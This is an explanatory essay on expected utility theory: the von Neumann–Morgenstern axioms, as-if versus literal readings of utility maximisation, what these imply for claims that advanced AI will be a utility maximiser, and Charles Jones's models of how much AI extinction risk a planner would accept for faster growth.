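# Utility maximisation as an economic model and as a literal decision rule for AI

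## What a utility function is and what its numbers mean

A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that the outcomes an agent prefers get higher numbers. An agent here is anything that chooses, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a machine. Economists and decision theorists use utility functions to describe choice, especially choice under risk, where an option can end in several ways. They calculate the expected utility of such an option by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. An agent that always takes the option with the highest expected utility is a utility maximiser.

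Economists mostly use utility maximisation as an as-if model, which means they use it to predict choices without claiming that the chooser actually maximises utility. Some writers on the risks of advanced AI treat utility as a real quantity, or expect a sufficiently capable system to decide by computing the expected utility of each option and taking the highest, which would make utility maximisation a literal decision rule. Whether the economists' model supports that expectation depends first on what the numbers in a utility function mean.

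### From a ranking to numbers

A utility function is built from a preference relation, which is an agent's ranking of options in pairs as better, worse or equally good. Decision theorists write A ≻ B when the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B when she is indifferent between them, and A ≿ B when she either prefers A or is indifferent.

A woman has a free week and ranks three ways of spending it. Staying at home (A) is the worst, a week in the mountains (B) is better, and a week by the sea (C) is the best, so C ≻ B ≻ A. Any three numbers that rise in that order, such as 1, 2 and 3 or −8, 0 and 100, make up a utility function for her. This kind of utility is ordinal, which means that the numbers show only how she ranks the options and the size of the gaps between them has no meaning.

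For a time, many economists thought utility could only rank options. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Vilfredo Pareto argued that social scientists could not accurately measure pleasure on a numerical scale and should limit themselves to ranking. In the 1930s, John Hicks and Roy Allen went further and wanted to exclude cardinal utility, in which the size of the gaps between numbers is meaningful, from economics altogether. Economists rebuilt their theory on preferences, but according to *Expected utility* (Quiggin, 2002), the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern brought cardinal utility back almost at once.

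They needed it because ordinal utilities generally don't determine how to choose between gambles. Suppose a travel agent offers the woman a coin toss between the sea and staying at home, in place of a certain week in the mountains. If home has a utility of 0, the mountains 1 and the sea 1,000, the toss has an expected utility of 500 and she should take it. If the mountains have a utility of 999 instead, she should refuse it. Both sets of numbers match her ranking. If that ranking were the only fact about her preferences, the instruction to maximise expected utility would not determine her choice.

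### Getting more than order out of gambles

Frank Ramsey saw the way out in 1926, and von Neumann and Morgenstern published a simpler version in 1944. An agent's choices between gambles reveal more than her choices between certainties. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the procedure, which begins by fixing two numbers at will. Give the worst outcome, A, the utility 0 and the best outcome, C, the utility 1. Then offer the woman a choice between B for certain and a lottery that yields C with some probability and A otherwise, and vary the probability. At a 50% chance of the sea she keeps the mountains. At 90% she takes the lottery. At 70% she is indifferent. If she ranks options by expected utility, the two must then have the same expected utility, and so

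u(B) = 0.7 × u(C) + 0.3 × u(A) = 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7.

The method also works for outcomes outside the original range. Suppose she prefers D, a month by the sea, to all the earlier outcomes. If she is indifferent between C for certain and an even chance of D or A, then 1 = ½ × u(D), so D has a utility of 2.

This procedure seems circular, because it finds her utilities by assuming that she ranks gambles by expected utility. But any measurement of something hidden relies on an assumption about how it shows itself, and the one made here can turn out to be false. Suppose the woman prefers the sea to the mountains when both are certain, but dreads a week at home so much that she would keep the mountains rather than accept a lottery with any chance of that, however small. Then no probability makes her indifferent, and the procedure yields no number for B. Von Neumann and Morgenstern worked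 out exactly what her preferences must be like for the procedure to succeed.

### The axioms and the theorem

Their conditions concern lotteries. Let L, M and N be lotteries, where a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with one prize, and let pL + (1−p)N be the compound lottery that gives L with probability p and N otherwise.

| Axiom | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any two lotteries the agent prefers one or is indifferent. | L ≻ M, or M ≻ L, or L ∼ M |
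| Transitivity | The ranking has no loops. | If L ≿ M and M ≿ N, then L ≿ N |
| Continuity | No lottery is so good or so bad that a small enough chance of it cannot leave a strict preference standing. | If L ≻ M ≻ N, then for some p and q strictly between 0 and 1, pL + (1−p)N ≻ M ≻ qL + (1−q)N |
| Independence | Mixing two lotteries with the same third one, in the same proportion, leaves their order alone. | L ≿ M exactly when pL + (1−p)N ≿ pM + (1−p)N, for every N and every p above 0 and up to 1 |

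*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists a fifth condition, reduction, which requires the agent to be indifferent between two gambles that give the same final prizes with the same probabilities, however many stages they have. Presentations with four axioms usually build this in by treating a lottery as just a list of prizes and probabilities.

The theorem has two parts. An agent's preferences satisfy the axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that, for any lottery L with probabilities pᵢ and any lottery M with probabilities qᵢ over the outcomes xᵢ,

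L ≿ M exactly when Σ pᵢu(xᵢ) ≥ Σ qᵢu(xᵢ).

This u is the agent's von Neumann–Morgenstern (vNM) utility function. The textbook *Game Theory* (2013) states that the axioms determine u up to a positive affine transformation, so multiplying all utilities by one positive number and adding a constant gives a function that represents the same preferences.

The proof works by substitution. The woman is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of C with A otherwise. By independence, replacing B with that lottery wherever it occurs does not change her ranking. A coin toss between B and A becomes a 35% chance of C with A otherwise. Every gamble over the three outcomes reduces in this way to some chance of C with A otherwise, and she prefers the gamble with the larger chance. An observer who knows only the figure 0.7 can therefore predict choices she has never faced. For example, she will take a 40% chance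 of the sea over a 50% chance of the mountains, with a week at home otherwise in both cases, because the second gamble is equivalent to a 35% chance of the sea.

That prediction holds only for an agent who satisfies the axioms, and many people do not. Maurice Allais devised the best-known case, which *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* presents with an urn of 80 red balls, 19 green and 1 blue. Gamble A pays £1,000 on green or blue. Gamble B pays £1,200 on green and nothing on blue. When red pays nothing in either gamble, many people choose B. When red pays £1,000 in both, the same people often switch to A, which now pays £1,000 for certain. Red pays the same in both gambles each time, so the expected utility comparison depends only on whether 0.20 × u(£1,000) is larger than 0.19 × u(£1,200) + 0.01 × u(£0). To fit the switch, the first quantity would have to be smaller in one choice and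 larger in the other, which is impossible for any utility function over sums of money. People who switch therefore violate the independence axiom and have no vNM function.

### What survives a change of scale

The uniqueness part of the theorem determines what an agent's utility numbers mean if she satisfies the axioms. For example, we can transform the woman's utilities using v = 20 + 50u.

| Outcome | u | v = 20 + 50u |
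|---|---|---|
| A (home) | 0 | 20 |
| B (mountains) | 0.7 | 55 |
| C (sea) | 1 | 70 |

The lottery with a 70% chance of C now has an expected utility of 0.7 × 70 + 0.3 × 20 = 55, which is again the utility of B. Because probabilities add up to 1, the expected value of v for any gamble is 20 plus 50 times the expected value of u. So u and v rank all gambles the same way, and none of her choices between gambles could be evidence for u over v.

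Any difference between the two columns therefore comes from the choice of scale. The sea has about 1.43 times the utility of the mountains on the u scale (1/0.7) and about 1.27 times on the v scale (70/55), but neither ratio describes her preferences. The ratio of the differences is the same on both scales. The step from A to B, divided by the step from B to C, is 0.7/0.3 on the u scale and 35/15 on the v scale, and both equal 7/3. This means that if she already has the mountains, she will risk a week at home for a chance at the sea only when the odds of getting the sea are better than 7 to 3.

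The vNM function measures utility on an interval scale, which means that both the zero and the unit are conventions. Celsius and Fahrenheit are also interval scales. Temperatures of 10 and 20 degrees Celsius are 50 and 68 degrees Fahrenheit, so a day that is "twice as warm" in Celsius is not twice as warm in Fahrenheit. With length, only the unit is a convention, so an arm four times as long as a pencil in centimetres is also four times as long in inches. An interval scale is enough to rank gambles, but it does not support statements such as "this outcome has twice the utility of that one".

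Nothing so far lets us compare utilities between people. Suppose the woman's brother ranks the three weeks in the same order and is also indifferent at 70%. His utilities can be written as 0, 0.7 and 1, like hers, or as 0, 700 and 1,000, because multiplying them all by a thousand changes none of his choices. Now suppose one of them must stay at home so that the other can go to the sea. If his utilities are on the small scale, the total is the same whoever goes. If they are on the large scale, the total is 1,000 if he goes and 1 if she goes. Both scales fit the gambles he would accept, so adding his utilities to hers requires a further assumption about how to match them. The same problem affects writing that counts utility in "utils" or "utilons" as if these were units of some substance.

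### Which comes first, the utility or the preference

Everything above took preferences as given and constructed the function from them. An older theory runs the other way. Daniel Bernoulli, a Swiss mathematician, proposed in 1738 that people value a risky prospect by the utility they expect from it. Moscati (2023), in *Behavioural and heuristic models are as-if models too*, points out that economists and philosophers often take Bernoulli's theory and von Neumann and Morgenstern's for one and the same, although they start from different things and posit different mechanisms. Read as an account of what goes on in a person's mind, Bernoulli's version has five steps:

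1. For each possible outcome of a lottery, the agent determines how much utility she would get from it.
2. She multiplies each utility by the probability of the outcome.
3. She adds up the products, which gives the expected utility of the lottery.
4. She does the same for every other lottery open to her.
5. She chooses the lottery with the highest total.

Suppose the woman has to choose between the mountains for certain and a lottery with an 80% chance of the sea and a 20% chance of a week at home. On Bernoulli's account, she calculates the lottery's expected utility from her utilities of 0 for home, 0.7 for the mountains and 1 for the sea, and chooses the lottery because the result, 0.8, is higher than 0.7.

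In von Neumann and Morgenstern's version, a decision maker starts with preferences over lotteries and takes the available lottery she most prefers. Moscati writes that the utility function "does not play any decisional role". The theorist uses it to summarise a ranking she already has, giving a lottery a higher number because she would choose it. The familiar picture of choice as a product of desires (the utilities) and beliefs (the probabilities) therefore fits only Bernoulli's version.

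Both versions have drawbacks. Bernoulli's requires the agent to multiply utilities by probabilities and add the results, while the preference-first version requires her to put every lottery she faces in an order without gaps or loops. Ranking looks easier, but Moscati doubts that real people can do either. The preference-first version also doesn't explain why she has the preferences she does. That may be acceptable when she is choosing between dishes in a restaurant, but for a gamble with a dozen possible outcomes, Bernoulli's version at least offers an explanation of where the preference came from, whether or not the explanation is true.

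The two functions can also differ in their values. Bernoulli's function expresses how much the agent wants each outcome, while the vNM function expresses her preferences between lotteries and so reflects anything that affects those preferences, including how she feels about risk itself. As a result, one function can curve upwards where the other curves downwards. Discussions in the 1950s made this clear, and Moscati singles out a 1954 article by Daniel Ellsberg and a 1957 book by Luce and Raiffa. *Between Worlds* (Moscati and Zappia, 2024) credits Ellsberg's article with being the first to clarify the peculiar sense in which von Neumann and Morgenstern had used the term "utility function".

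The woman's case shows how this can happen. Suppose the pleasure she would take in the mountains is exactly halfway between the pleasures of home and the sea, so a Bernoulli function gives B the value 0.5. She also dislikes leaving her holiday to chance, so she won't give up the mountains for less than a 70% chance of the sea, and her vNM utility for B is 0.7. If she applied Bernoulli's five steps to her pleasures, she would accept a 60% chance of the sea, because 0.6 is more than 0.5, but she refuses it. If she had been applying those steps, both functions would have fitted the same choices, and so could have differed only in zero and unit.

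Economists commonly model this kind of caution as declining marginal utility, meaning that each extra pound adds less utility than the last. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* objects that a person's attitude to risk is separate from how much they value extra money. Someone could value each extra pound equally and still avoid risks, or value each one less than the last and still love a gamble. The vNM function combines both attitudes, so a bend in it could come from either or both.

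### Three things "maximiser" can mean

Calling an agent a "maximiser" can mean that a utility function fits the agent's choices, that a utility function causes them, or that a utility function measures what is good, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

The theorem proves only the claim of fit. If the woman's preferences satisfy the axioms, some utility function matches all her choices between lotteries, and she can be represented as a maximiser, whatever produces those choices. An observer can test for fit without knowing anything about her psychology.

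A utility function causes her choices if something in her holds the values 0, 0.7 and 1, or equivalent values, and she chooses as she does because of a calculation on them. She could behave the same way without that calculation. For example, she might have learned a rule of thumb never to give up the mountains for a gamble with less than a seven in ten chance of the sea. Her choices over such offers would fit the function perfectly, but she would not be multiplying anything. That rule would give her no guidance on a gamble between four other destinations, so a good fit over many unfamiliar gambles is some evidence of a more general mechanism. Establishing that the mechanism is Bernoulli's would still require looking at how the agent works.

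*Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the argument behind the claim about goodness. The argument is that a rational agent's preferences satisfy the axioms, that by the theorem a function then represents those preferences, that this function is the agent's true utility function, and that a rational agent therefore ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The theorem proves only the second step. The first step needs a defence of the axioms as requirements of reason, and the usual one is that agents who violate them can fall victim to money pumps, which are series of trades that leave them worse off by their own ranking. The third step is a separate premise, and it is false for the woman who dislikes chance if her true utility is the pleasure she takes in each holiday. Even if every premise is granted, the conclusion is only about how she should rank gambles given what she wants.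 If she puts the sea first only because she is wrong about the weather there, her utility function still gives the sea the highest number, just as it would if she were right.

The sentence "a sufficiently advanced AI system will be a utility maximiser" can have any of these meanings. It can be a claim about fit, which predicts that the system's choices will be consistent enough for some function to match them. It can also be a causal claim about the system's internal workings, which could be false even if the system's choices were perfectly consistent. Inferring the causal claim from the claim about fit requires a further premise about how the system produces its choices, and the vNM theorem does not contain one.

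## How economists use utility as an as-if model

The economist Milton Friedman and the statistician Leonard Savage gave the as-if reading of utility maximisation its standard form in a 1948 article on choice under risk. Moscati quotes their central claim that people making a certain class of decisions "behave as if they calculated and compared expected utility". They did not claim that anyone performs the calculation, and they held that the theory would be no less valid if people denied calculating anything or if psychologists found no trace of a calculation.

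Their example was an expert billiard player. An observer could predict his shots very well by supposing that he knows the formulas for the paths of the balls, judges the angles accurately by eye and solves the equations instantly. Nobody believes he does this, but the predictions are good because he would not be an expert unless he could reach much the same results in some other way.

### What counts as evidence against the model

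Friedman (1966), in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, first published in 1953, applied the same idea to economic theory as a whole. He argued that the only relevant test of a hypothesis is to compare its predictions with experience. Economists should reject a hypothesis if experience contradicts its predictions often, or more often than those of a rival, but not because its assumptions are unrealistic. For example, the formula for a body falling in a vacuum predicts very well how long a compact ball takes to drop from a roof, even though the ball falls through air. The formula fails badly for a feather. In Friedman's view, the hypothesis includes a statement of where the formula works, which only experience can supply.

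Friedman also accepted that a successful prediction does not show which mechanism produced the outcome. Suppose the price of a good rises by exactly the amount of a new tax on it. This could happen in a competitive market where firms can supply any quantity at the same cost, or under a monopoly facing the right kind of demand. Further evidence can rule out some explanations, but infinitely many always remain, so economists must choose among them partly by simplicity and fruitfulness. A simple theory needs little information to make a prediction, and a fruitful one makes precise predictions over a wide area. By this reasoning, even if a utility function predicted every choice a person makes, that would not show that she computes expected utilities.

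A better account of the mechanism can still be preferable if it predicts more. Friedman imagines the hypothesis that the leaves of a tree position themselves as if each one were trying to get as much sunlight as possible and knew the relevant physics. It correctly implies that leaves are generally denser on the south side of a tree, unless something shades that side. But he prefers the explanation that leaves grow where sunlight reaches them, because it belongs to a theory that covers more phenomena and has survived more tests.

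Economists still treat utility maximisation as an as-if model. In *The complexity of the consumer problem*, Gilboa, Postlewaite and Schmeidler (2021) write that it "does not assume that a mental process of maximization actually takes place". They add that the model often fails even as a description of behaviour. In their example, John buys a coffee and a newspaper every morning for slightly over $3. He dislikes public transport and knows that he could finance a small car for $99 a month, but thinks he cannot afford it. Mary points out that he could pay for the car by giving up the coffee and the newspaper, and he does so. She told him nothing new about cars, prices or his income. If he had already been maximising a utility function over everything he could afford, her remark would not have changed what he bought.

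Gilboa and colleagues blame the number of combinations John would have to consider. They prove that when goods come in whole units, the consumer's problem is NP-complete, which means that a proposed solution is easy to check but no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. *Complexity and economics* (2011) defends the as-if reading against this argument. Consumer theory requires only that some utility function fit the consumer's choices, and if any function does, then so does one that is easy to maximise whatever the budget. This answers the objection that consistent behaviour would take superhuman calculation, but the model still does not fit John, because his choices changed while his tastes, income and the prices stayed the same.

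### Allais's urn and Rabin's theorem

Maurice Allais's urn example shows that two choices are enough to make the expected utility model fail. Suppose a man chooses between two gambles on the colour of a ball drawn from an urn. If he takes the riskier gamble when red pays nothing in both, an economist using the model will predict that he will not switch to the safer one when red pays £1,000 in both. Many people do switch. A common explanation is that the safer gamble now pays £1,000 for certain, and people give certainty extra weight, which expected utility does not allow for.

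Many people would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or winning $110. Economists who use expected utility commonly explain this by declining marginal utility. In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin published a calibration theorem showing that this explanation has absurd consequences for anyone who would refuse the bet at every level of wealth. A simple version of the argument uses the utility of the last $100 that such a person owns as its unit.

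1. She refuses the bet, so winning $110 would add no more utility than losing $100 would take away. The next $110 is therefore worth at most 1 unit to her.
2. Because no dollar adds more than the one before it, the last $100 of that $110 is worth at most 100/110, or 10/11, of a unit.
3. If she were $110 richer, she would refuse the bet again. The following $110 is therefore worth at most 10/11 of a unit, the $110 after that at most (10/11)², and so on.
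4. All possible winnings together are worth at most 1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + … = 11 units.
5. As she loses money, each $110 costs her at least a tenth more than the one before. The first costs at least 1.1 units, the second at least 1.1², and nine of them, or $990, cost at least 1.1 + 1.1² + … + 1.1⁹, which is about 14.9 units.

She must therefore refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning any sum, including a billion dollars. Almost anyone who could afford to lose $1,000 would accept the billion-dollar bet.

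The argument does not require her to refuse the small bet at every level of wealth, and a millionaire might accept it. If she would refuse it at every level of wealth between $1,000 below her present level and $11,000 above it, the same steps imply that she would refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or winning $5 million.

Rabin's result is evidence against using the curvature of a utility function for total wealth to explain caution over small sums. One alternative is to measure gains and losses from a person's current wealth and give losses more weight. Someone who counts a dollar lost twice as much as a dollar won refuses the small bet, because the $110 gain is less than twice the $100 loss, but accepts the large one, because the $5,000,000 gain is more than twice the $1,000 loss.

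A utility function fitted to choices about one kind of risk may also mispredict choices about another. Moscati cites studies in which people appeared more averse to risk when they chose home insurance than when they chose car insurance. In other experiments, people preferred one lottery when asked one way and a different lottery when asked another way, though in theory both methods should have given the same answer.

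### Whether the mechanism has to be real

Failures like these led some researchers to build behavioural models, which change parts of expected utility theory to fit what people do in experiments. Many behavioural economists concluded that a model should also describe how people really decide. Colin Camerer and George Loewenstein, for instance, judge a theory by how well it identifies the real causes of behaviour. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky developed the leading behavioural model of risk, cumulative prospect theory. In this model, people value outcomes as gains and losses and use decision weights in place of probabilities, so a person might treat a 50% chance as if it were 25%.

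Nathan Berg and Gerd Gigerenzer replied in 2010 that behavioural economics relies on as-if arguments, just as the older theory does. In prospect theory, people still multiply values by weights, add up the products and choose the option with the highest total, and the formula is more complicated than the one for expected utility. Moscati adds that the weights are puzzling if taken literally, because a person who turns a probability of 50% into a weight of 25% must know the true probability, know that the weight is wrong, and still decide by the weight.

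Gigerenzer and his colleagues prefer heuristics, or simple rules of thumb, which they present as real mental processes. One of these is the priority heuristic. Suppose lottery A pays $120 with a 10% chance and otherwise nothing, and lottery B pays $50 with a 15% chance and otherwise $5. The heuristic has the chooser go through these steps:

1. Compare the worst outcomes. They differ by $5, which is less than a tenth of the highest prize, so go on.
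2. Compare the probabilities of the worst outcomes. They are 90% and 85%, and the difference is less than 10 percentage points, so go on.
3. Compare the best outcomes. $120 is more than $50, so choose A.

None of these steps involves multiplying a utility by a probability, but Moscati argues that the priority heuristic is also an as-if model. The heuristic is meant only for choices in which neither lottery clearly dominates the other or has at least twice its expected value, so people would have to calculate expected values to know whether to use it. It also ignores every outcome between the best and the worst, which conflicts with experimental evidence. After choosing, people do not usually recall comparing a difference with a tenth of the largest prize.

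People might make the calculations unconsciously, but Moscati argues that the only support for this claim could be its fit with their choices, which is the same support that an as-if model has. He concludes that as-if modelling is legitimate. A fictional mechanism can organise economists' thinking, help them work out how behaviour would change if a preference changed, and suggest how to fix the model when a prediction fails.

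He limits this defence to current decision theory, in which respectable theories propose incompatible mechanisms, and he allows that a future theory might deserve a literal reading. His case also depends on people being bad at arithmetic and able to observe little of their own thinking. If engineers could watch a machine compute expected utility, neither limitation would be a reason to treat it as a fiction in that machine.

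### Preferences as mental states or as patterns of choice

If a utility function only represents preferences, economists still have to explain what a preference is. Behaviourists about preference identify it with choice. On their view, known as revealed preference theory, a person prefers X to Y if she chooses X, or would choose it, when Y is also available. Mentalists hold that a preference is a state of mind that helps to cause the choice. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, a mentalist about human preferences, argues that economists in practice treat preferences as total comparative evaluations, which rank options by everything a person considers relevant to her choice.

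Hausman's objection to revealed preference theory is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. In *Objects of revealed preference*, Schwarz illustrates the objection with someone who prefers apples to bananas but takes a banana because she wrongly thinks the apple is wax. Her choice does not reveal a preference for bananas. Hausman adds that game theory needs preferences over outcomes that a player cannot choose between, because another player's move decides which of them occurs.

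Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who defends a version of revealed preference theory, replies that economists should describe the options as the chooser sees them. Described that way, the choice was between a banana and a wax apple. She also counts hypothetical choices as well as actual ones, and she sees an advantage in a theory that leaves out the psychological causes of preference. Hausman answers that a disposition to choose the apple if one believed it was real is already a mental state. He concedes that economists can attribute preferences to committees, animals and robots, as dispositions that depend on beliefs, although those dispositions will have different causes than they do in humans.

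Schwarz finds both positions too crude. Someone may only suspect that the apple is wax, and then her choice depends on how strongly she suspects it and how much she would mind. Savage's theory can handle this by treating the apple as a gamble between a real one and a wax one. Schwarz thinks it is harder to decide how to describe the options. A person who takes the apple may want to leave the banana for a friend, or may like to take whatever is on the left. If the description includes everything she might care about, no option ever comes up twice, so there is no pattern of choices from which to construct a utility function. Economists usually avoid this problem by assuming that people care only about bundles of goods, which makes the model usable but misrepresents anyone who cares about other things.

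In *There is no utility function*, the statistician Gelman denies that utility functions exist, partly because people often have no preference until someone asks them for one. A reader replied under his post that a utility function is a modelling device, and that asking whether it is real is like asking whether a vacuum is. This is a good defence of the economists' practice, but it gives up the idea that people literally have utility functions.

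The game theorist Ken Binmore uses the term "causal utility fallacy" for taking the model literally and saying that a person chose an option because its utility was higher. Suppose an economist repeatedly offers a man tea or coffee, sees him take coffee every time, and writes u(coffee) = 1 and u(tea) = 0. She gave coffee the higher number because he chose it, so if she then uses that number to explain his next cup, she is explaining his choices by her own summary of them. A mentalist can still say that he took coffee because he preferred it, and on Bernoulli's theory the utilities themselves would be causes, but her record of his choices does not establish either claim.

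### Small worlds and large worlds

In 1954 Savage extended expected utility theory from gambles with known probabilities to cases such as horse races, where people must supply their own probabilities. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, points out that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply this theory outside a small world. *Making decisions in large worlds* explains the term with two proverbs that Savage used. A small world is one in which a person can always look before she leaps, while a large world has some bridges that she cannot cross until she comes to them.

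Binmore reads the restriction as a condition on where a person's probabilities come from. The person starts with gut feelings, then asks herself what she would believe after receiving each piece of information she might later get. Her answers will probably contradict one another, so she adjusts the ones she is least confident in until they are all consistent. On this reading, she does most of her thinking before the theory applies, because a single set of starting probabilities and Bayes' rule (the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence) can summarise her beliefs only once her answers are consistent.

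Savage similarly revised his own choices after he met Allais in Paris and learned that his answers to Allais's problem were inconsistent. He changed them until they fitted his axioms. His first answers are evidence against the theory as a way to predict behaviour, but he used it as a standard for correcting them. It could be a good standard even if people seldom meet it unprompted.

People cannot make these adjustments in advance for events that nobody has thought of. Binmore's examples include the credit crunch of 2007–2008 and the discoveries of modern physics, since no one would argue that Newton should have considered whether a photon might be in two places at once. After such a surprise, a person may need a new list of possibilities, which Bayes' rule cannot provide. Binmore also doubts that consistency always deserves priority. Physicists know that quantum theory and relativity are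 inconsistent where they overlap, but they keep both because each predicts accurately in its own domain. He concludes that Savage's theory is a good modelling tool but not the only rational way to decide in every situation.

Experiments with another urn give this reading some support. The urn, adapted from one Daniel Ellsberg proposed, holds 10 red balls and 20 that are black or white in an unknown proportion. People usually prefer a bet on red to a bet on black. If they also prefer red to white, no probabilities fit their choices, because black and white would each have to be less likely than 1/3 but add up to 2/3. Binmore suggests that many such experiments put subjects in a large world by how they present the urn, and that the results depend heavily on whether subjects suspect the experimenter of manipulating the draw. When he and two colleagues used a small-world setting, they found very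 little aversion to unknown probabilities.

Binmore reports that expected utility theory performs reasonably well only if researchers screen their subjects, for example by excluding people who answer the same question differently when the wording changes. He grants that most worlds of interest are large and that people behave irrationally much of the time.

### Why economists keep the model for some purposes

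According to Binmore, people frequently behave in markets as theories of rationality predict, but the same theories predict individual decisions poorly, and expected utility does especially badly. Some economists add that markets drive out firms and traders who choose badly. An economist who studies prices can therefore often ignore errors that would ruin a forecast of what one household will do. Binmore also has no objection to using utility maximisation in game theory, because a game specifies every possible move and outcome in advance, which makes it a small world almost by definition.

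The model's simplicity also counts in its favour. Cumulative prospect theory adds a reference point and two weighting functions to expected utility. Moscati notes a dispute over whether behavioural models fit more data because they describe real mental processes or only because they have more adjustable parts. He thinks economists should compare rival models by how well they account for choices and by how simple and easy to use they are. By that standard, an economist could use a utility function of total wealth for decisions about lifetime savings but not for a $100 bet, where Rabin's theorem shows that it fails.

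Gilboa and colleagues make a similar division by income. A graduate student on $25,000 a year has little left after rent and food, so she can compare another concert with another pair of jeans, and her choices may well be consistent enough for a utility function to describe them. A few years later she is an assistant professor with a budget about ten times as large. Her tastes may hardly have changed, but she could now buy diamonds or a box at the opera, or save for the education of children she does not yet have, and she cannot picture all the combinations. Gilboa and colleagues see much less reason to expect her choices to fit the model now.

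In an earlier article, Gilboa and Schmeidler stated as a general principle that the model predicts behaviour reliably mostly when it seems to match how consumers see their own problem. Friedman would have economists find the model's limits by checking its predictions case by case. If Gilboa and Schmeidler are right, evidence about how people actually decide can also help show where those predictions will hold.

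## How the shape of the utility curve decides economists' answers about AI risk

Economists have begun to use utility functions to ask how much risk of human extinction from AI would be worth accepting for faster economic growth. Nobody has faced this choice before, so economists have no record of behaviour to fit a utility function to. They instead work out what a social planner would choose if she decided for everyone and maximised expected utility. The answer depends heavily on how quickly utility levels off as people get richer, which economists have to assume.

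### Constant relative risk aversion

Most of these calculations use one family of functions, in which c is a person's yearly consumption and γ is a number that the economist picks:

u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ = 1.

Economists call this constant-relative-risk-aversion (CRRA) utility. A person with this utility function is equally willing to gamble a given percentage of her consumption whether she is rich or poor, and a higher γ makes her more cautious. At consumption c, an extra dollar adds c^(−γ) to her utility. Doubling her consumption reduces that amount to a half if γ is 1, a quarter if γ is 2 and an eighth if γ is 3.

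With log utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount, about 0.69, so utility can rise without limit. With γ = 2, the function is −1/c. If present consumption is set to 1, the first doubling raises utility from −1 to −1/2, and the second raises it to −1/4. Each doubling adds half as much as the last, and utility never rises above zero. Every CRRA function with γ above 1 has an upper bound.

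The negative numbers make no difference to gambles over money alone, but when one outcome is death, the planner must place it on the same scale. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones gives death a utility of 0 and adds a constant, ū, to the utility of being alive. If γ is above 1, ū is also the upper limit on the utility of a year of life, however rich a person becomes.

He chooses ū to match how much Americans value their lives. A typical estimate is $10 million for a 40-year-old with 40 years left, or $250,000 a year. Average consumption is around $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years' consumption. To match that figure, ū must be 6 for log utility, 7 for γ = 2 and 6.5 for γ = 3. The three curves then give the same value of life at today's consumption, but different gains from becoming richer.

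A one-shot calculation, simpler than the models in Jones's paper, shows how much the shape of the utility curve matters. Suppose the planner can either leave everyone with their present consumption or use an AI that kills everyone with probability p and otherwise permanently multiplies consumption by 55. She is indifferent when (1−p) × u(55) = u(1), so the highest risk she will accept is 1 − u(1)/u(55).

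| Curve | u(1) | u(55) | Highest acceptable risk | The same with unlimited consumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 (log) | 6 | 10.01 | 40% | anything below 100% |
| γ = 2 | 6 | 6.98 | 14% | 14% |
| γ = 3 | 6 | 6.50 | 8% | 8% |

The ratio u(1)/u(55) is meaningful here because both utilities are measured relative to death, which makes it a ratio of differences. Every row uses the same facts and the same present value of life, so the fall in acceptable risk from 40% to 8% comes entirely from the change in the curve.

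### Growth against extinction

In Jones's first model, the planner decides how long to run an AI that raises consumption by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of ending the world. At the start, a year of life is worth six years' consumption. The planner should run the AI until it is worth ten, when the expected loss from a 1% chance of ending the world equals the gain from 10% more consumption.

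The value of life rises with consumption, but at very different speeds on different curves. With log utility, it reaches ten only when consumption is about 55 times its present level. That takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction over the whole period is about one in three. With γ = 2, a rise in consumption of 57% is enough, so she stops after 4.5 years and a total risk of 4%. With γ = 3 she stops after 2.4 years and a risk of 2%. (The one in three is lower than the 40% in the one-shot calculation because she stops when another year is no longer worth the risk, and at that point the whole bargain still leaves her better off than refusing it.)

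If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, she should continue only while a year of life is worth less than five years' consumption. A year of life is already worth six, so she never starts, even with log utility. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up" and uses them to show how sensitive the answer is to the level of risk.

People with the same utility function and the same beliefs about AI could also want opposite policies because their incomes differ. With γ = 2, someone who consumes twice the US average values a year of life at 13 years of her own consumption, and would not start the AI even at a yearly risk of 1%. Someone who consumes half the average values it at 2.5 years, and would start the AI at a yearly risk of 2%.

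### Unlimited wealth and longer lives

Jones's second model puts the whole extinction risk at the moment of adoption and asks how large it can be before the planner should refuse. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption either grows by 10% a year or becomes infinite at once, a case he calls a singularity. He also considers an AI that halves the death rate, which would raise life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. These are the highest risks that the planner would accept:

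| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, half the deaths | Singularity | Singularity, half the deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly log) | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

With γ = 2, even infinite consumption justifies a risk of only 7.1%, half the one-shot figure, because people would also have become richer without the AI. With log utility, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for an immediate singularity. Jones finds that unappealing and notes that much of economics uses values of γ above 1. His reaction is a reason to doubt log utility, but it also means that he is choosing the curve partly by judging the answer it gives.

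Lower mortality raises the risk the planner would accept, because the ceiling on utility does not limit the gain from living longer. Suppose each year of life always had the same utility. The planner discounts future years at 1% (after allowing for births), and deaths add another 1%. Halving the death rate lowers the total from 2% to 1.5%. The value of the future is inversely proportional to this rate, so she would accept a risk of 1 − 1.5/2, or 25%, for longer lives alone. That accounts for most of the 26.5% in the bottom row.

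When Jones lowers the planner's discount rate, so that she cares more about the distant future, the acceptable risk in the singularity case for γ = 2 falls to 3.1% if mortality stays the same but rises above 90% if the AI halves it. Halving mortality has such a large effect partly because longer lives make the population larger, and a utilitarian planner counts everyone alive.

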